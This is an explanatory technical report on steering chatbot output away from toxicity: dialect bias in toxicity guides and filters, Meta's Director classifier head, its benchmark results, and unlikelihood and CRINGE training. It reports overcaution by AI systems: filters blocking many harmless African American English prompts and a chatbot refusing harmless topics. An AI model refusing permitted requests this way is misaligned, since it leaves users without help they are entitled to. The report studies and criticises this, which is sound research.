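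The gap between the dialects widened as the guidance got stronger. Unguided GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on mainstream English. With GeDi at the highest strength in this comparison, perplexity was almost 400 times as high on African American English as on mainstream English. GeDi's default strength of 30 made perplexities nearly infinite, so the researchers set it to 0.3 for the main comparison.

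Perplexity rises sharply when a model gives almost no probability to a few words that a person used, even if the model could write a decent reply without them. The ratio of 400 therefore doesn't mean that replies to speakers of the dialect would be 400 times worse. To test the model's own writing, the researchers also gave GPT-2 the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had it add 30 tokens to each. Three crowdworkers compared each guided continuation with an unguided one.

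All four methods reduced toxicity, but they usually lowered the quality of the text too, and more so after prompts in African American English. More than 80% of the judges found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt than plain GPT-2's. Judges preferred GeDi for relevance half as often on African American English prompts as on mainstream ones. GeDi continued one prompt in the dialect with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Each comparison used one of the four methods at random, so the results for a single method and dialect may rest on a dozen or so prompts. The overall pattern is more reliable because it appeared across methods and in the perplexity test.

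A chatbot with this problem would understand some users less well unless they switched to mainstream English. It might also refuse to discuss harmless subjects. Xu, Pathak and colleagues cite Microsoft's Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### How a biased classifier suppresses harmless words

The bias starts in the labelled comments. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for those groups appear disproportionately often in toxic examples. Annotators who don't know African American English also mistake it for abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence, including work by Sap and colleagues (2019), who found that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were also more likely to rate the dialect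 as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

A guide applies this bias every time the model chooses a token. Suppose "gay" is four times as common in toxic comments as in clean ones. By Bayes' rule, it would score 0.2 for being clean, compared with 0.5 for a neutral word. At a guide strength of 5, the probability of "gay" relative to the neutral word would fall to about 1% of its original value, even in a sentence about a wedding.

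Dialect affects many tokens in a sentence, so small penalties compound. Suppose the guide scores a dialect spelling 0.45 and the standard spelling 0.50. At strength 5, each dialect spelling becomes 41% less likely relative to the standard one, and a sentence with ten of them becomes about 200 times less likely. A filter classifier with the same bias would make only one decision, about the finished message.

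That doesn't make filters fair, because perplexity can hide their bias. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit on how much a filter can raise the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, then for a text of n tokens:

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

A filter that rejects 9,999 out of every 10,000 texts that mention women would raise a model's loss on 100-token texts by at most 0.092, which is a 10% increase in perplexity. The model would almost never mention women, but its perplexity would look nearly normal. A small increase in perplexity is therefore weak evidence of fairness, though a large increase is good evidence of bias.

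### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to label the training comments more accurately. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. Relabelling addresses the problem in the training data itself, but it is expensive for large datasets. Researchers can also use training methods meant to make classifiers ignore misleading correlations, but Xu, Pathak and colleagues described these methods as far from perfect in 2021.

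Lowering the guide strength reduces the bias immediately, but it also lets more toxicity through. Small custom guides such as DExperts' anti-experts might do better, since a community could choose its own examples and leave out slurs that its members have reclaimed. Liu and colleagues suggested this kind of personalisation but did not test it.

### Newer classifiers and reward models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 examine classifiers and reward models that could guide decoding, but not text generated with them. The results suggest that the bias against identity words has weakened, while dialect remains a problem.

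Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models as hate-speech classifiers. They filled each of 421 sentence templates with the names of seven groups in turn, so that only the group changed. The models no longer flagged harmless sentences much more often for some groups than for others. The remaining gaps in the full test set came mostly from reclaimed slurs, which the set included for only some groups.

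Two of the models instead missed more hate against women, with miss rates 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points higher than when the same sentences targeted other groups. Their explanations often described sentences such as "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike. Giving them a definition of hate speech that mentioned sex did not close the gap. A guide built on one of these classifiers would probably allow the word "gay" but also let some misogyny through.

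Dialect still causes false alarms in some safety filters. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators on prompts in five English dialects. One filter, PromptGuard, blocked 44% of harmless prompts in African American English, 23 percentage points more than in standard American English. Typos that changed the text by a similar amount did not explain the effect. The gaps for Indian English were close to zero, so the filters weren't rejecting every non-standard dialect.

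Reward models, which score how good a reply is, show a less consistent bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used fixed rules to translate a standard test into African American English and gave it to 17 reward models. The models' accuracy at picking the better of two replies fell by four percentage points on average, and significantly for 12 of them. All 17 scored the mainstream versions higher than the translations. But when people had written both versions, only six scored the mainstream one higher, so awkward machine translation may explain part of the first result.

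The direction of the bias can also depend on the length of the text being scored. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that reward models gave isolated words from African American English higher scores than words found only in standard English. In longer passages they often penalised the dialect, by an amount that varied with the task and the model. A developer who tested a guide only on single words could therefore conclude that it favours the dialect, even though it suppresses the dialect in full replies.

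## How Director puts a classifier inside the language model

FUDGE and PACER both need a separate classifier, which takes up memory and has to score candidate tokens one by one. Director avoids both problems by adding the classifier to the language model as an extra output layer. One run of the model over the prefix then gives every token in the vocabulary both a next-token probability and a safety score. Arora and colleagues presented the design at a conference in November 2022.

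### Two heads on one transformer

After a transformer processes the prefix, it predicts the next token from a list of numbers, h. In the 400-million-parameter BlenderBot that Arora and colleagues used for their safety experiments, h contains 1,024 numbers.

An ordinary language model has one output layer on top of the transformer, the language-model head, which stores 1,024 weights for each token in the vocabulary. To score token i, it multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in the token's list, w_i, and adds up the results. The sum is written w_i · h. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

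P_LM(i) = exp(w_i · h) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h)

Director also passes h to a classifier head, which has its own list of weights, u_i, for each token. This head uses a sigmoid function instead of softmax:

P_class(safe | prefix, i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u_i · h))

Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so one token's probability can rise only if others fall. That suits choosing a single next word but not scoring safety, because almost any word can safely continue a friendly conversation. The sigmoid scores each token independently, so thousands of tokens can score close to 1 at once.

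*Beyond Maximum-Likelihood Training* (Arora, 2024) illustrates the two heads with invented scores for tokens that could follow "I like sports, but dislike". "Sports" would contradict the first clause, and "you" would be rude. The last two columns of the table show the product of the scores at two guide strengths, rescaled over these five tokens.

| Next token | Language-model head | Classifier head | Result at strength 1 | Result at strength 5 |
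|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| being | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| dogs | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| sports | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 | below 0.000001 |
| you | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | below 0.000001 |

At strength 1, "sports" is still slightly more likely than "dogs", because the language-model head rated it 25 times as probable.

### Why one pass scores every candidate

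FUDGE's classifier takes the candidate token as part of its input, so it must evaluate each candidate separately. Director's classifier head takes only h, which depends on the prefix alone. The head has separate weights u_i for each candidate, so a single matrix multiplication of these weights with h scores all the candidates at once. Language models already compute their next-token probabilities this way.

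The classifier reads from left to right, like the language model, so it can use the same cached keys and values. A classifier that reads text in both directions would have to process the whole text again for each new token.

Director gains this speed by using the candidate only in the final multiplication. FUDGE's classifier runs the prefix and the candidate through all its layers together, so it can model in detail how the two combine. Director's restriction probably does little harm, since the language-model head has the same one and still predicts text well.

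### How much the extra head adds

The classifier head has 1,024 weights for each token in the vocabulary, one for each number in h. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, lists a default vocabulary of 8,008 tokens for BlenderBot. With that vocabulary, the head adds about 8.2 million parameters, or 2% of the model. The separate classifier in Arora and colleagues' versions of FUDGE and PACER had 300 million parameters.

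A larger vocabulary makes the head larger. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, according to *BabyStories* (2023), so a head for an h of the same size would have about 51 million parameters. That is roughly 14% of GPT-2 Medium, the model that Arora and colleagues used to study repetition. The share is smaller in bigger models because most of the added parameters go into the transformer's layers. In the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, h has 2,560 numbers, according to *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, and a classifier head would add less than 1% to the model's parameters.

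The extra computation depends on how BlenderBot's layers are split between its encoder, which reads the conversation once, and its decoder, which runs again for every token of the reply. The appendix to the Director paper lists 22 encoder layers and 2 decoder layers, but *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) lists 2 encoder layers and 22 decoder layers for a model of the same size and family. The Director appendix seems to have the numbers reversed, because 2 encoder layers and 22 decoder layers come to about 400 million parameters, which matches the model's size, while the opposite arrangement comes to about 320 million. With 22 decoder layers, the classifier head adds 2% to 3% to the computation for each token.

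Adolphs and colleagues also tried a version that adds just two parameters, a and b. It reuses the language-model head's score for each token and rescales it before applying the sigmoid:

P_class(safe | prefix, i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · (w_i · h) + b)))

If a is positive, the more probable of two tokens also gets the higher safety score, so multiplying the two heads' outputs can't change the order of the candidates. This version can still make a toxic token less likely than a safe one, but only because training on the labelled text changes the weights that both heads share.

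### Training on ordinary and labelled text

The two heads learn from different texts. The language-model head trains on ordinary text, which for the safety experiments was Reddit conversations, using the usual loss:

L_LM = −Σ_t log P_LM(x_t | prefix)

The classifier head trains on labelled text. Arora and colleagues used Wikipedia comments and the hostile messages that Facebook's researchers had collected in 2019 and 2020. As in FUDGE, every token gets the label of the whole message. If c is that label, safe or toxic, the loss for one token is:

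L_class = −log P_class(c | prefix, x_t)

This loss pushes each token's safety score towards 1 in a safe message and towards 0 in a toxic one, since P_class(toxic) is 1 minus the safety score.

The joint loss adds the two with a weight:

L_train = L_LM + γ · L_class

Training alternates between batches of ordinary text, which use only the language-modeling loss, and batches of labelled text, which use only the classification loss. Each batch updates the shared transformer and the head for its loss. Training starts from BlenderBot's weights, so the model can already converse, and only the classifier head is new.

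The language-model head still learns from Reddit text, including abusive text, and Director relies on the classifier head to counteract the effect. Toxic examples never directly lower a token's probability in the language-model head.

Most of the labelled safety data consists of single messages, but BlenderBot needs both a message to read and a reply to score. Arora and colleagues used each message as both. They also tried leaving the message to read empty, and training only on longer conversations, but duplicating the messages worked best on validation data.

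Duplication gives the classifier head an unrealistic advantage during training. The encoder processes the whole message before the head scores its first word, so that score can already reflect an insult later in the message. When the chatbot writes a reply, the encoder has only the conversation so far. But a duplicated insult also looks like a chatbot answering abuse by repeating it, which the unguided BlenderBot often does. Labelling these examples as toxic may train Director not to repeat abuse, which could explain why duplication worked.

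Labels can also apply to individual tokens. To reduce repetition, Arora and colleagues had GPT-2 generate text and used a program to mark every token in a repeated phrase. This needed no human labelling, and the harmless words around a repeated phrase kept their positive labels. Toxicity is harder to label this way because no simple rule identifies the offending words.

### Combining the heads

To write a reply, Director multiplies the outputs of the two heads at each step and rescales the products to sum to 1:

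P(x_t) ∝ P_LM(x_t | prefix) · P_class(safe | prefix, x_t)^γ

This is the formula the other guided decoders use, with the classifier head as the guide. Director can then pick the next token with any of the usual decoding rules, including beam search.

Because of the rescaling, only differences between the candidate tokens' safety scores matter. If the classifier head gives every token 0.1 after an abusive message, the result is the same as if it had given every token 0.9. The head therefore doesn't need to measure accurately how dangerous a conversation is, as long as it ranks the candidate tokens well and clearly separates the bad ones from the rest.

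Arora and colleagues tested the classifier head on a toxic reply from the unguided BlenderBot. The offensive tokens' scores ranked in the lowest tenth. Developers can use such scores to see which words Director is steering away from, which is harder with a filter that gives a whole message one score.

### One symbol for two settings

Director uses γ for two different settings. During training, γ is the weight of the classification loss, which controls how strongly the labelled text changes the shared transformer. When the chatbot is in use, γ is the guide strength, which is the exponent on the safety score. Developers can set the two independently and change the guide strength without retraining.

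The best values varied by task. The table's last column gives the weight of label normalisation, an additional loss that some versions used.

| Task | γ in training | γ in use | Weight of label normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxicity | 0.1 or 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Avoiding contradictions | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoiding repetition | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The paper gives the training weight for toxicity as 0.2 in one part of its appendix and 0.1 in another. The difference is probably unimportant, since the researchers compared values that were much further apart. The guide strength of 1 for contradictions follows from Bayes' rule. Toxicity needed a much higher strength, perhaps because abusive prefixes make insults so likely that a moderate penalty isn't enough.

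Arora and colleagues tested training weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 on toxicity, each with a range of guide strengths. As is usual in guided decoding, replies became safer as the guide strength rose, but their quality in ordinary conversation steadily declined.

Giving the classification loss a lower weight in training also produced safer replies. This is more surprising, because a higher weight should help the classifier if it has any effect. One possible explanation is overfitting. The labelled data is tiny compared with the Reddit data, and a high weight could make the transformer memorise features of particular comments rather than learn what makes a message toxic.

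### Most safety scores get no training signal

The classifier head scores all 8,008 tokens at every step, but a labelled text provides a label for only one of them, the token that came next. Suppose the comment "You are a complete idiot" is labelled toxic. After "You are a complete", training lowers the score of "idiot". The comment provides no label for "moron", which would be just as bad, or for "delight", which would be fine.

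The language-model head doesn't have this problem because its probabilities sum to 1, unlike the outputs of independent sigmoids. Raising the probability of the correct token lowers the others, so every position trains the whole vocabulary.

Other comments partly fill the gap, because "moron" will be the next token in some of them. But a rare token may hardly ever appear in the data. Its score in most contexts is then arbitrary, because it depends on the token's starting weights and on changes to the shared transformer. A high guide strength amplifies this noise, as it does any noise in a classifier's scores.

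Arora and colleagues' remedy, which they call explicit label normalisation, is an extra loss that pulls the scores of all the other tokens towards 0.5. For a vocabulary of V tokens, one can write it as:

L_norm = δ · (1 / (V − 1)) · Σ_{i ≠ x_t} (P_class(safe | prefix, i) − 0.5)²

The last column of the table above lists the weight δ. A score of 0.5 from the head means there is no evidence either way. Tokens that all score 0.5 keep their relative probabilities from the language model, so the guide doesn't affect the choice among them where the labels provide no information.

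With 0.5 as the neutral score, the guide can lower a token's likelihood by a much larger factor than it can raise it. At strength 5, a token that scores 1 becomes 32 times as likely relative to a neutral token, because (1/0.5)⁵ = 32, while a token that scores 0.05 becomes 100,000 times less likely. This balance seems sensible for safety, but a factor of 32 is still enough to favour words that often appear in safe messages over equally harmless words that don't.

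A drawback of the extra loss is that, in the example above, it also pulls "moron" towards 0.5, partly undoing what the head learned from comments where that word was the insult. The loss averages over thousands of tokens, so it affects each one only slightly at any single position, and a common insult can still end up with a low score. A rare insult has fewer labels to counteract the pull. Arora and colleagues found that label normalisation helped in most of their tests and recommended trying it in other applications.

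### Training only the new head

Joint training changes the transformer, so Director's language-model head no longer gives exactly the same probabilities as the original BlenderBot. Setting the guide strength to 0 turns off the classifier but doesn't undo these changes.

Arora and colleagues also tested a frozen variant, which avoids the problem. They kept the transformer and the language-model head fixed and trained only the classifier head on the labelled text. With the guide strength at 0, this variant is identical to the base model. Developers could also remove or replace the classifier head without otherwise changing how the chatbot talks. Training adjusts only about 8.2 million parameters and no longer needs ordinary text, since the language-model head isn't being trained.

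The frozen variant was a weaker classifier than the jointly trained one. A single linear layer can use only information that the transformer makes easy to extract, and the frozen transformer learned only to predict words. During joint training, the transformer can adapt h for both predicting words and detecting abuse. PPLM's one-layer classifier has the same limitation as the frozen variant.

Developers could also choose a design between these two, giving the classifier head several layers of its own or letting the heads share only the lower layers of the transformer. Arora and colleagues report that such designs improved the classifier in preliminary experiments but used more memory and slowed generation somewhat. In BlenderBot, each additional decoder layer would add about 17 million parameters, twice as many as the classifier head has.

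### Limitations of the design

Arora and colleagues found that joint training slightly raised the language-model head's perplexity in some experiments. They think this is because the two tasks compete for the same weights, and suggest that the problem might disappear in larger models, which have more capacity. The frozen variant avoids the problem because it leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

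Director also needs labelled examples, whereas an ordinary language model can learn from any text. Large labelled collections already existed for toxicity. For other faults, developers would have to pay people to label examples or find an automatic method, as the researchers did for repetition. The researchers trained a separate model for each fault and left combining toxicity, contradiction and repetition in one model to future work.

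Adolphs and colleagues, three of whom had worked on Director, later wrote that because Director changes the model's architecture, it is harder to apply to existing models and software than a method that changes only the training loss. Software for standard language models uses one output layer and would need new code to combine two. Developers also need the model's weights, so they can't add a classifier head to a chatbot they can reach only through a company's online interface. GeDi can steer such a model if the interface returns token probabilities.

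Anyone who downloads Director can still turn off its built-in classifier by setting the guide strength to 0. The chatbot will then choose its words using only its language-model head, which learned from Reddit conversations, including abusive ones. Xu and colleagues had raised a similar objection to separate filters, which anyone who downloads an open chatbot can leave out.

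## Director's measured safety, speed and fluency

In tests by Arora and colleagues, Director made a small BlenderBot much safer with abusive users than any rival method did, and it took only slightly longer to reply than the unguided chatbot. Human judges also found a large improvement, but they considered far more of Director's replies unsafe than the automatic scores suggest. Director's replies to abuse also tended to be generic, a flaw that the experiment's measure of conversational quality could not detect.

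### The toxicity experiment

Every system in the main test was built on the same 400-million-parameter BlenderBot, trained on Reddit conversations. Each replied to toxic comments from the Wikipedia Toxic Comments test set, and an evaluation classifier labelled the replies safe or unsafe. The three competing methods were a reranker, FUDGE and PACER, and each used a separate 300-million-parameter classifier. These classifiers and Director's classifier head were all trained on the same three sets of labelled comments and conversations.

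Arora and colleagues tried various settings on validation data and chose those that best balanced safety and generation F1. The table shows how the chosen versions did on the test prompts. The F1 scores come from ordinary ConvAI2 conversations, and the last column compares each system's time with the unguided chatbot's.

| System | Classifier accuracy | Generation F1 | Seconds per reply | Relative time |
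|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 0.607 | 0.159 | 0.228 | 1.0 |
| Reranker | 0.746 | 0.153 | 0.247 | 1.1 |
| FUDGE | 0.628 | 0.154 | 1.988 | 8.7 |
| PACER | 0.731 | 0.155 | 3.726 | 16.3 |
| Director | 0.903 | 0.156 | 0.316 | 1.4 |
| Director, frozen | 0.775 | 0.157 | 0.523 | 2.3 |
| Director, label normalisation | 0.933 | 0.158 | 0.286 | 1.3 |

By this measure, Director cut the share of unsafe replies from 39% to 10%, or to 7% with label normalisation, while the reranker cut it to 25%. The frozen variant, which trains only the new head, did little better than the reranker, so most of Director's lead over the reranker came from also training the transformer on the labelled text.

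The results were similar for a BlenderBot with 3 billion parameters. It was slightly less safe than the smaller model when unguided, with a classifier accuracy of 0.561. FUDGE raised this to 0.598, the reranker to 0.666, PACER to 0.714 and Director to 0.862. F1 stayed between 0.154 and 0.158. Arora and colleagues reused the training settings from the smaller model, so Director might have done better with settings tuned for the larger one.

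Director's lead was much smaller when the task was to avoid contradicting earlier parts of the conversation. Another classifier judged 77.0% of the unguided chatbot's replies free of contradictions, compared with 87.0% for the reranker, 88.0% for FUDGE, 91.5% for PACER and 92.1% for Director. Label normalisation raised Director's score to 94.2%. The unguided chatbot contradicted itself less often than it answered abuse with abuse, so the other methods had more good candidates to choose from.

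### How fair the comparison was

The reranker should have had a great advantage, because it chose its replies with the same classifier that was used to evaluate them. If the reranker always picked the candidate with the highest safety score, it failed only when the classifier rated every candidate unsafe. That happened for a quarter of the prompts, and no other way of choosing among the same candidates could have scored better.

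This is good evidence that guiding each token works better than reranking, but only when the reranker relies on beam search. If BlenderBot had produced ten independent candidates for each prompt, each with a 61% chance of being safe, all ten would have been unsafe about once in 11,000 prompts. The real failure rate was much higher, partly because some prompts almost always provoke abuse, and probably also because the candidates were so alike. A reranker that draws random samples would have more varied candidates to choose from. DeepMind's reranker worked this way and reduced toxicity far more than PPLM did. Arora and colleagues didn't test a reranker of this kind, so we don't know whether Director would beat one.

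FUDGE may also have been at a disadvantage. It could choose only among BlenderBot's ten most probable tokens, and it may have used a weaker guide strength than Director. Arora and colleagues describe FUDGE as multiplying the classifier's probabilities by the language model's, with no exponent, while Director used a strength of 5 in the toxicity test. FUDGE was 27 percentage points behind Director in that test, but came within about four points in the contradiction test, where Director's strength was 1. However, the researchers varied the "mixing weights" of several methods, so they may have tried stronger settings for FUDGE.

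Arora and colleagues trained the evaluation classifier on the same three datasets as Director's classifier head. They call it independent because they trained it separately, and they checked that it classified human-labelled Wikipedia comments about as well as earlier safety classifiers. But two classifiers trained on the same labels probably miss many of the same insults, and the evaluation counts any insult that both miss as a safe reply.

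The test prompts were also similar to the training data, which included other comments from the same Wikipedia collection, so Director might do worse with real users. Meta trained BlenderBot 3's safety filter on the same three collections. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* reports that the filter's F1 for detecting offensive messages was 84.0 on Wikipedia comments and 51.4 on conversations from the public demo. The demo figure is unfairly low because the filter had already removed what it could detect, but Meta's researchers also attribute the difference partly to the demo conversations being unlike Wikipedia comments.

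### What human judges found

Human judges compared Director with the unguided BlenderBot on 150 of the toxic prompts.

| | BlenderBot alone | Director |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, human judges | 54 of 150 (36%) | 107 of 150 (71%) |
| Safe replies, evaluation classifier | 61% | 90% |
| Judged the better reply | 17 | 67 |

The judges had no preference on the other 66 prompts. When they did have one, they chose Director 80% of the time, far more often than chance would explain.

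People judged nearly three in ten of Director's replies unsafe, while the classifier flagged only one in ten. With 150 prompts, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The classifier overestimated the safety of both systems, but Director's improvement over the other system was at least as large in the human test (35 percentage points) as in the classifier test (30 points).

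The classifier's leniency may be because a politely worded reply can still go along with an abusive comment. People are likely to notice this, but a classifier trained mostly on single messages may not detect it.

The judges did not see replies from the reranker, FUDGE or PACER, so the human test shows that Director is safer than unguided decoding. Only the automatic classifier's scores show that it is safer than those three methods.

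### Speed

In the toxicity test, Director took 39% longer per reply than the unguided chatbot, or 25% longer with label normalisation, though Arora and colleagues describe it as "almost as fast". The reranker took 8% longer despite running a second model, because that model processes each candidate only once, after BlenderBot has generated it. In the contradiction test, Director was slightly faster than the unguided chatbot, taking 0.190 seconds per reply compared with 0.195.

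The classifier head can't account for these differences, as it adds only 2% to 3% to the computation for each token. All three versions of Director do the same computation per token, yet their times in the toxicity test ranged from 0.286 to 0.523 seconds. Reply length is one likely cause, because the times are per reply and a chatbot that answers abuse at greater length will seem slower. Other programs running on the same machines could also have affected the times. Director probably slows generation only slightly, but measuring the slowdown properly would require times per token.

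FUDGE took about 9 times as long as the unguided chatbot in the toxicity test, and PACER took about 16 times as long. In the contradiction test, both took about 38 times as long. These differences are too large for measurement noise to matter much.

PACER was surprisingly slow, given that it needs little extra computation when it checks only 5% of positions. Arora and colleagues therefore probably ran it at or near the setting that needs the most computation. That setting worked best in tests by PACER's inventors, so the toxicity comparison was probably fair to PACER on safety but not on speed.

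Director's memory advantage shrinks as the chatbot grows. A separate 300-million-parameter classifier adds 75% to the parameters of a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot, but only 0.2% to those of the largest, 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3. But a small classifier might not classify a large chatbot's replies accurately, and Arora and colleagues point out that a larger one would make FUDGE and PACER even slower.

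### Fluency and variety

The F1 scores in the toxicity test differ by at most 0.006, which suggests that none of the methods harmed ordinary conversation much. But F1 is a very weak test. The nonsense reply that Dinan and colleagues used to beat every ConvAI2 entrant scores the equivalent of 0.205 on the same validation data, well above every system in the table. Friendly conversations also contain little for a safety guide to suppress, so these scores don't measure the quality of replies to abuse.

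The published examples of those replies are polite but don't always make sense. One user swore at the reader and demanded an end to "harrassing messages". The unguided BlenderBot denied harassing anyone and swore back. Director replied, "I'm sorry. I didn't mean to hurt your feelings." Another user said they would stop editing the English Wikipedia and told an administrator he didn't deserve the position. Director thanked the user for "the offer" and said it had neither the time nor the inclination. Arora and colleagues acknowledge Director's replies can become generic or drift off topic, but suggest this might be a good strategy with hostile users.

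Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) at Tsinghua University, who had no part in developing Director, measured this loss of variety in *Click*. They prompted each system with the hostile conversations from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and used nucleus sampling to generate 25 replies per prompt. Every system was built on a 365-million-parameter BlenderBot. Diversity is again the number of distinct three-token sequences divided by text length.

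| System | Prompts with an unsafe reply | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on safe replies | 45.0% | 5.23 | 0.46 |
| DExperts | 30.3% | 8.92 | 0.44 |
| GeDi | 18.7% | 7.10 | 0.15 |
| Director | 16.4% | 7.93 | 0.29 |
| Click | 8.4% | 6.48 | 0.56 |

Click, the team's own method, trains the chatbot to give its unsafe replies a lower probability than its safe ones, and needs no guide during generation. Its score may be inflated, because the classifier that labelled its training examples also graded the results. This matters less when comparing the other methods, of which Director was the safest. Unlikelihood training and the CRINGE loss, which like Click train on negative examples without using a guide, did about as badly as fine-tuning on safe replies.

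Director's replies were 37% less diverse than the fine-tuned chatbot's, and GeDi's were even less diverse. Director's perplexity was also about 50% higher, so its replies were less predictable despite being less varied. A larger BlenderBot computed the perplexity, and it may assign a low probability to an apology that follows an insult. If so, part of the increase comes from Director's politeness rather than poor writing.

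Human judges found little wrong with individual replies. They compared Director with Click on 100 prompts and found Click's reply more fluent in 19% of judgments and Director's in 17%. Each system's reply was more relevant in 21%. The main drawback of Director's safety therefore seems to be that its replies are too similar to one another, which judges can't notice when they see one reply at a time. A user who provoked the chatbot repeatedly would probably get tired of reading similar apologies.

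### Training Director on users' ratings

Director can learn from any label that separates good replies from bad ones. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) trained its classifier head on users' ratings of a chatbot's replies. The team was at Meta and included two of Director's designers. Their study measured helpfulness rather than toxicity, but unlike the toxicity experiment, it compared Director with a reranker in live conversations with people.

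First, 152 crowdworkers proposed 1,108 tasks for a chatbot with internet access, such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. Crowdworkers then chatted with such bots and rated every reply as good or bad. If a reply was bad, they explained why in their own words and identified the step that had gone wrong. They then provided a better search query, pointed out the relevant passage in the search results or wrote a better reply. The conversation continued from the corrected version, so one mistake didn't derail the rest.

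The resulting dataset, FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search), contains over 210,000 messages in more than 14,000 conversations. Good replies could train both of Director's heads, while bad replies trained only the classifier head.

The researchers tested two chatbots of about 3 billion parameters, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. SeeKeR writes out the relevant information from its search results before composing a reply. In the table, "module feedback" means corrections to individual steps, such as the search query and the choice of passage. The figures are the share of replies that crowdworkers rated good in new conversations.

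| Feedback used | Method | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Ratings | Reranker | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Ratings | Fine-tuning on top-ranked replies | 36.4% | n/a |
| Ratings | Director | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Users' better replies | Fine-tuning | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Module feedback | Fine-tuning | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Ratings and module feedback | Director | 47.0% | 59.1% |

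Director beat the reranker by slightly less than two percentage points with each chatbot, a far smaller lead than in the toxicity test. Xu, Ung and colleagues reported statistical significance only against the chatbots without feedback, so Director's lead over the reranker could be due to chance, although it appeared with both chatbots.

Detailed corrections helped more than ratings. With BlenderBot 2, ratings alone added 4.6 percentage points through Director, while module feedback alone added 8.8. Using both added 13.8, so Director learned something from the ratings that the chatbot had not learned from the corrections. Better replies suggested by users also helped BlenderBot 2 more than ratings did, but ratings helped SeeKeR more. Ratings need only a click, so a company could collect many more of them than written corrections.

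The crowdworkers also scored each whole conversation out of 5. Ratings alone did not improve these scores, even though they slightly raised the share of good replies. Director averaged 3.07 with BlenderBot 2, compared with 3.09 without feedback, and 3.48 with SeeKeR, compared with 3.52. Its scores improved only when module feedback was added, to 3.38 with BlenderBot 2 and 3.73 with SeeKeR.

In a follow-up study, *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) found that Director also helps when most replies have no rating. They kept the ratings and corrected replies for only 20% of the chatbot's messages in FITS, then trained a classifier to predict the missing ratings and another model to rewrite bad replies using the users' written complaints. The classifier was about 75% accurate when given only the conversation and the reply, and about 95% accurate when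 also given the user's next message.

Fine-tuning BlenderBot 2 on the resulting good replies raised the share of good replies in new conversations from 33.2% to 41.9%. Using Director to learn from the bad replies as well raised the share to 45.5%, close to the 47.0% Director had reached with the complete feedback. Shi and colleagues note that the method relies on users explaining what went wrong, which the crowdworkers had to do but the public often wouldn't.

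All the feedback in both studies came from paid crowdworkers. Xu, Ung and colleagues warn that some members of the public would deliberately give misleading feedback, which could teach a chatbot toxic behaviour. A classifier head trained on such ratings would steer the chatbot towards the replies it was meant to prevent.

### Whether BlenderBot 3 used Director

Meta's August 2022 launch announcement for *BlenderBot 3* suggests that the public chatbot used Director. Meta wrote that it had combined SeeKeR and Director, and that "our approach uses a new learning algorithm called Director". The *BlenderBot 3* project page only lists Director among the earlier work that the chatbot depends on.

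The 175-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 probably did not use Director. Xu, Ung and colleagues, several of whom worked on BlenderBot 3, name Director wherever they used it with the smaller chatbots, but they list the 175-billion-parameter version as trained with module feedback and don't mention Director. In their tests, crowdworkers rated 64.8% of this version's replies good. The announcement also covers the research around the chatbot, which may explain why Director is so prominent in it.

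BlenderBot 3 also had a separate safety filter, so its record with the public would be weak evidence about Director. In 2023, Meta trained the chatbot's successor, BlenderBot 3x, on good and bad replies using the CRINGE loss instead of Director. The CRINGE loss discourages bad replies without adding a second head.

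## Unlikelihood training and the CRINGE loss compared with Director

Unlikelihood training and the CRINGE loss use negative examples to change the language model's weights. The chatbot then generates text as usual, without a classifier head or guide. In the main comparison, run at Meta, unlikelihood training made BlenderBot much safer, but not as safe as Director did. CRINGE did about as well as Director or slightly better. In a test outside Meta, Director did much better than both.

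### The unlikelihood loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues designed the unlikelihood loss to stop language models from repeating themselves (*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, 2019). When their baseline model always picked the most probable word, 44% of the four-word sequences in its text were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text.

The ordinary training loss, −log p, raises a token's probability p. For a token the model should not produce, unlikelihood training uses this loss instead:

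L_UL = −log(1 − p)

The loss is close to 0 when p is close to 0. It is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.99. Training multiplies this loss by a weight α and adds it to the ordinary loss on good text.

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) extended the method to chatbots in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They trained on replies labelled as contradicting something in the conversation, and penalised every token in them. The same procedure works for replies labelled toxic.

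### Where the probability goes

The gradient shows how strongly the loss pushes each token's score, the number that softmax turns into a probability. Write s_bad for the bad token's score. By the chain rule:

∂L_UL/∂s_bad = 1/(1 − p) · p(1 − p) = p

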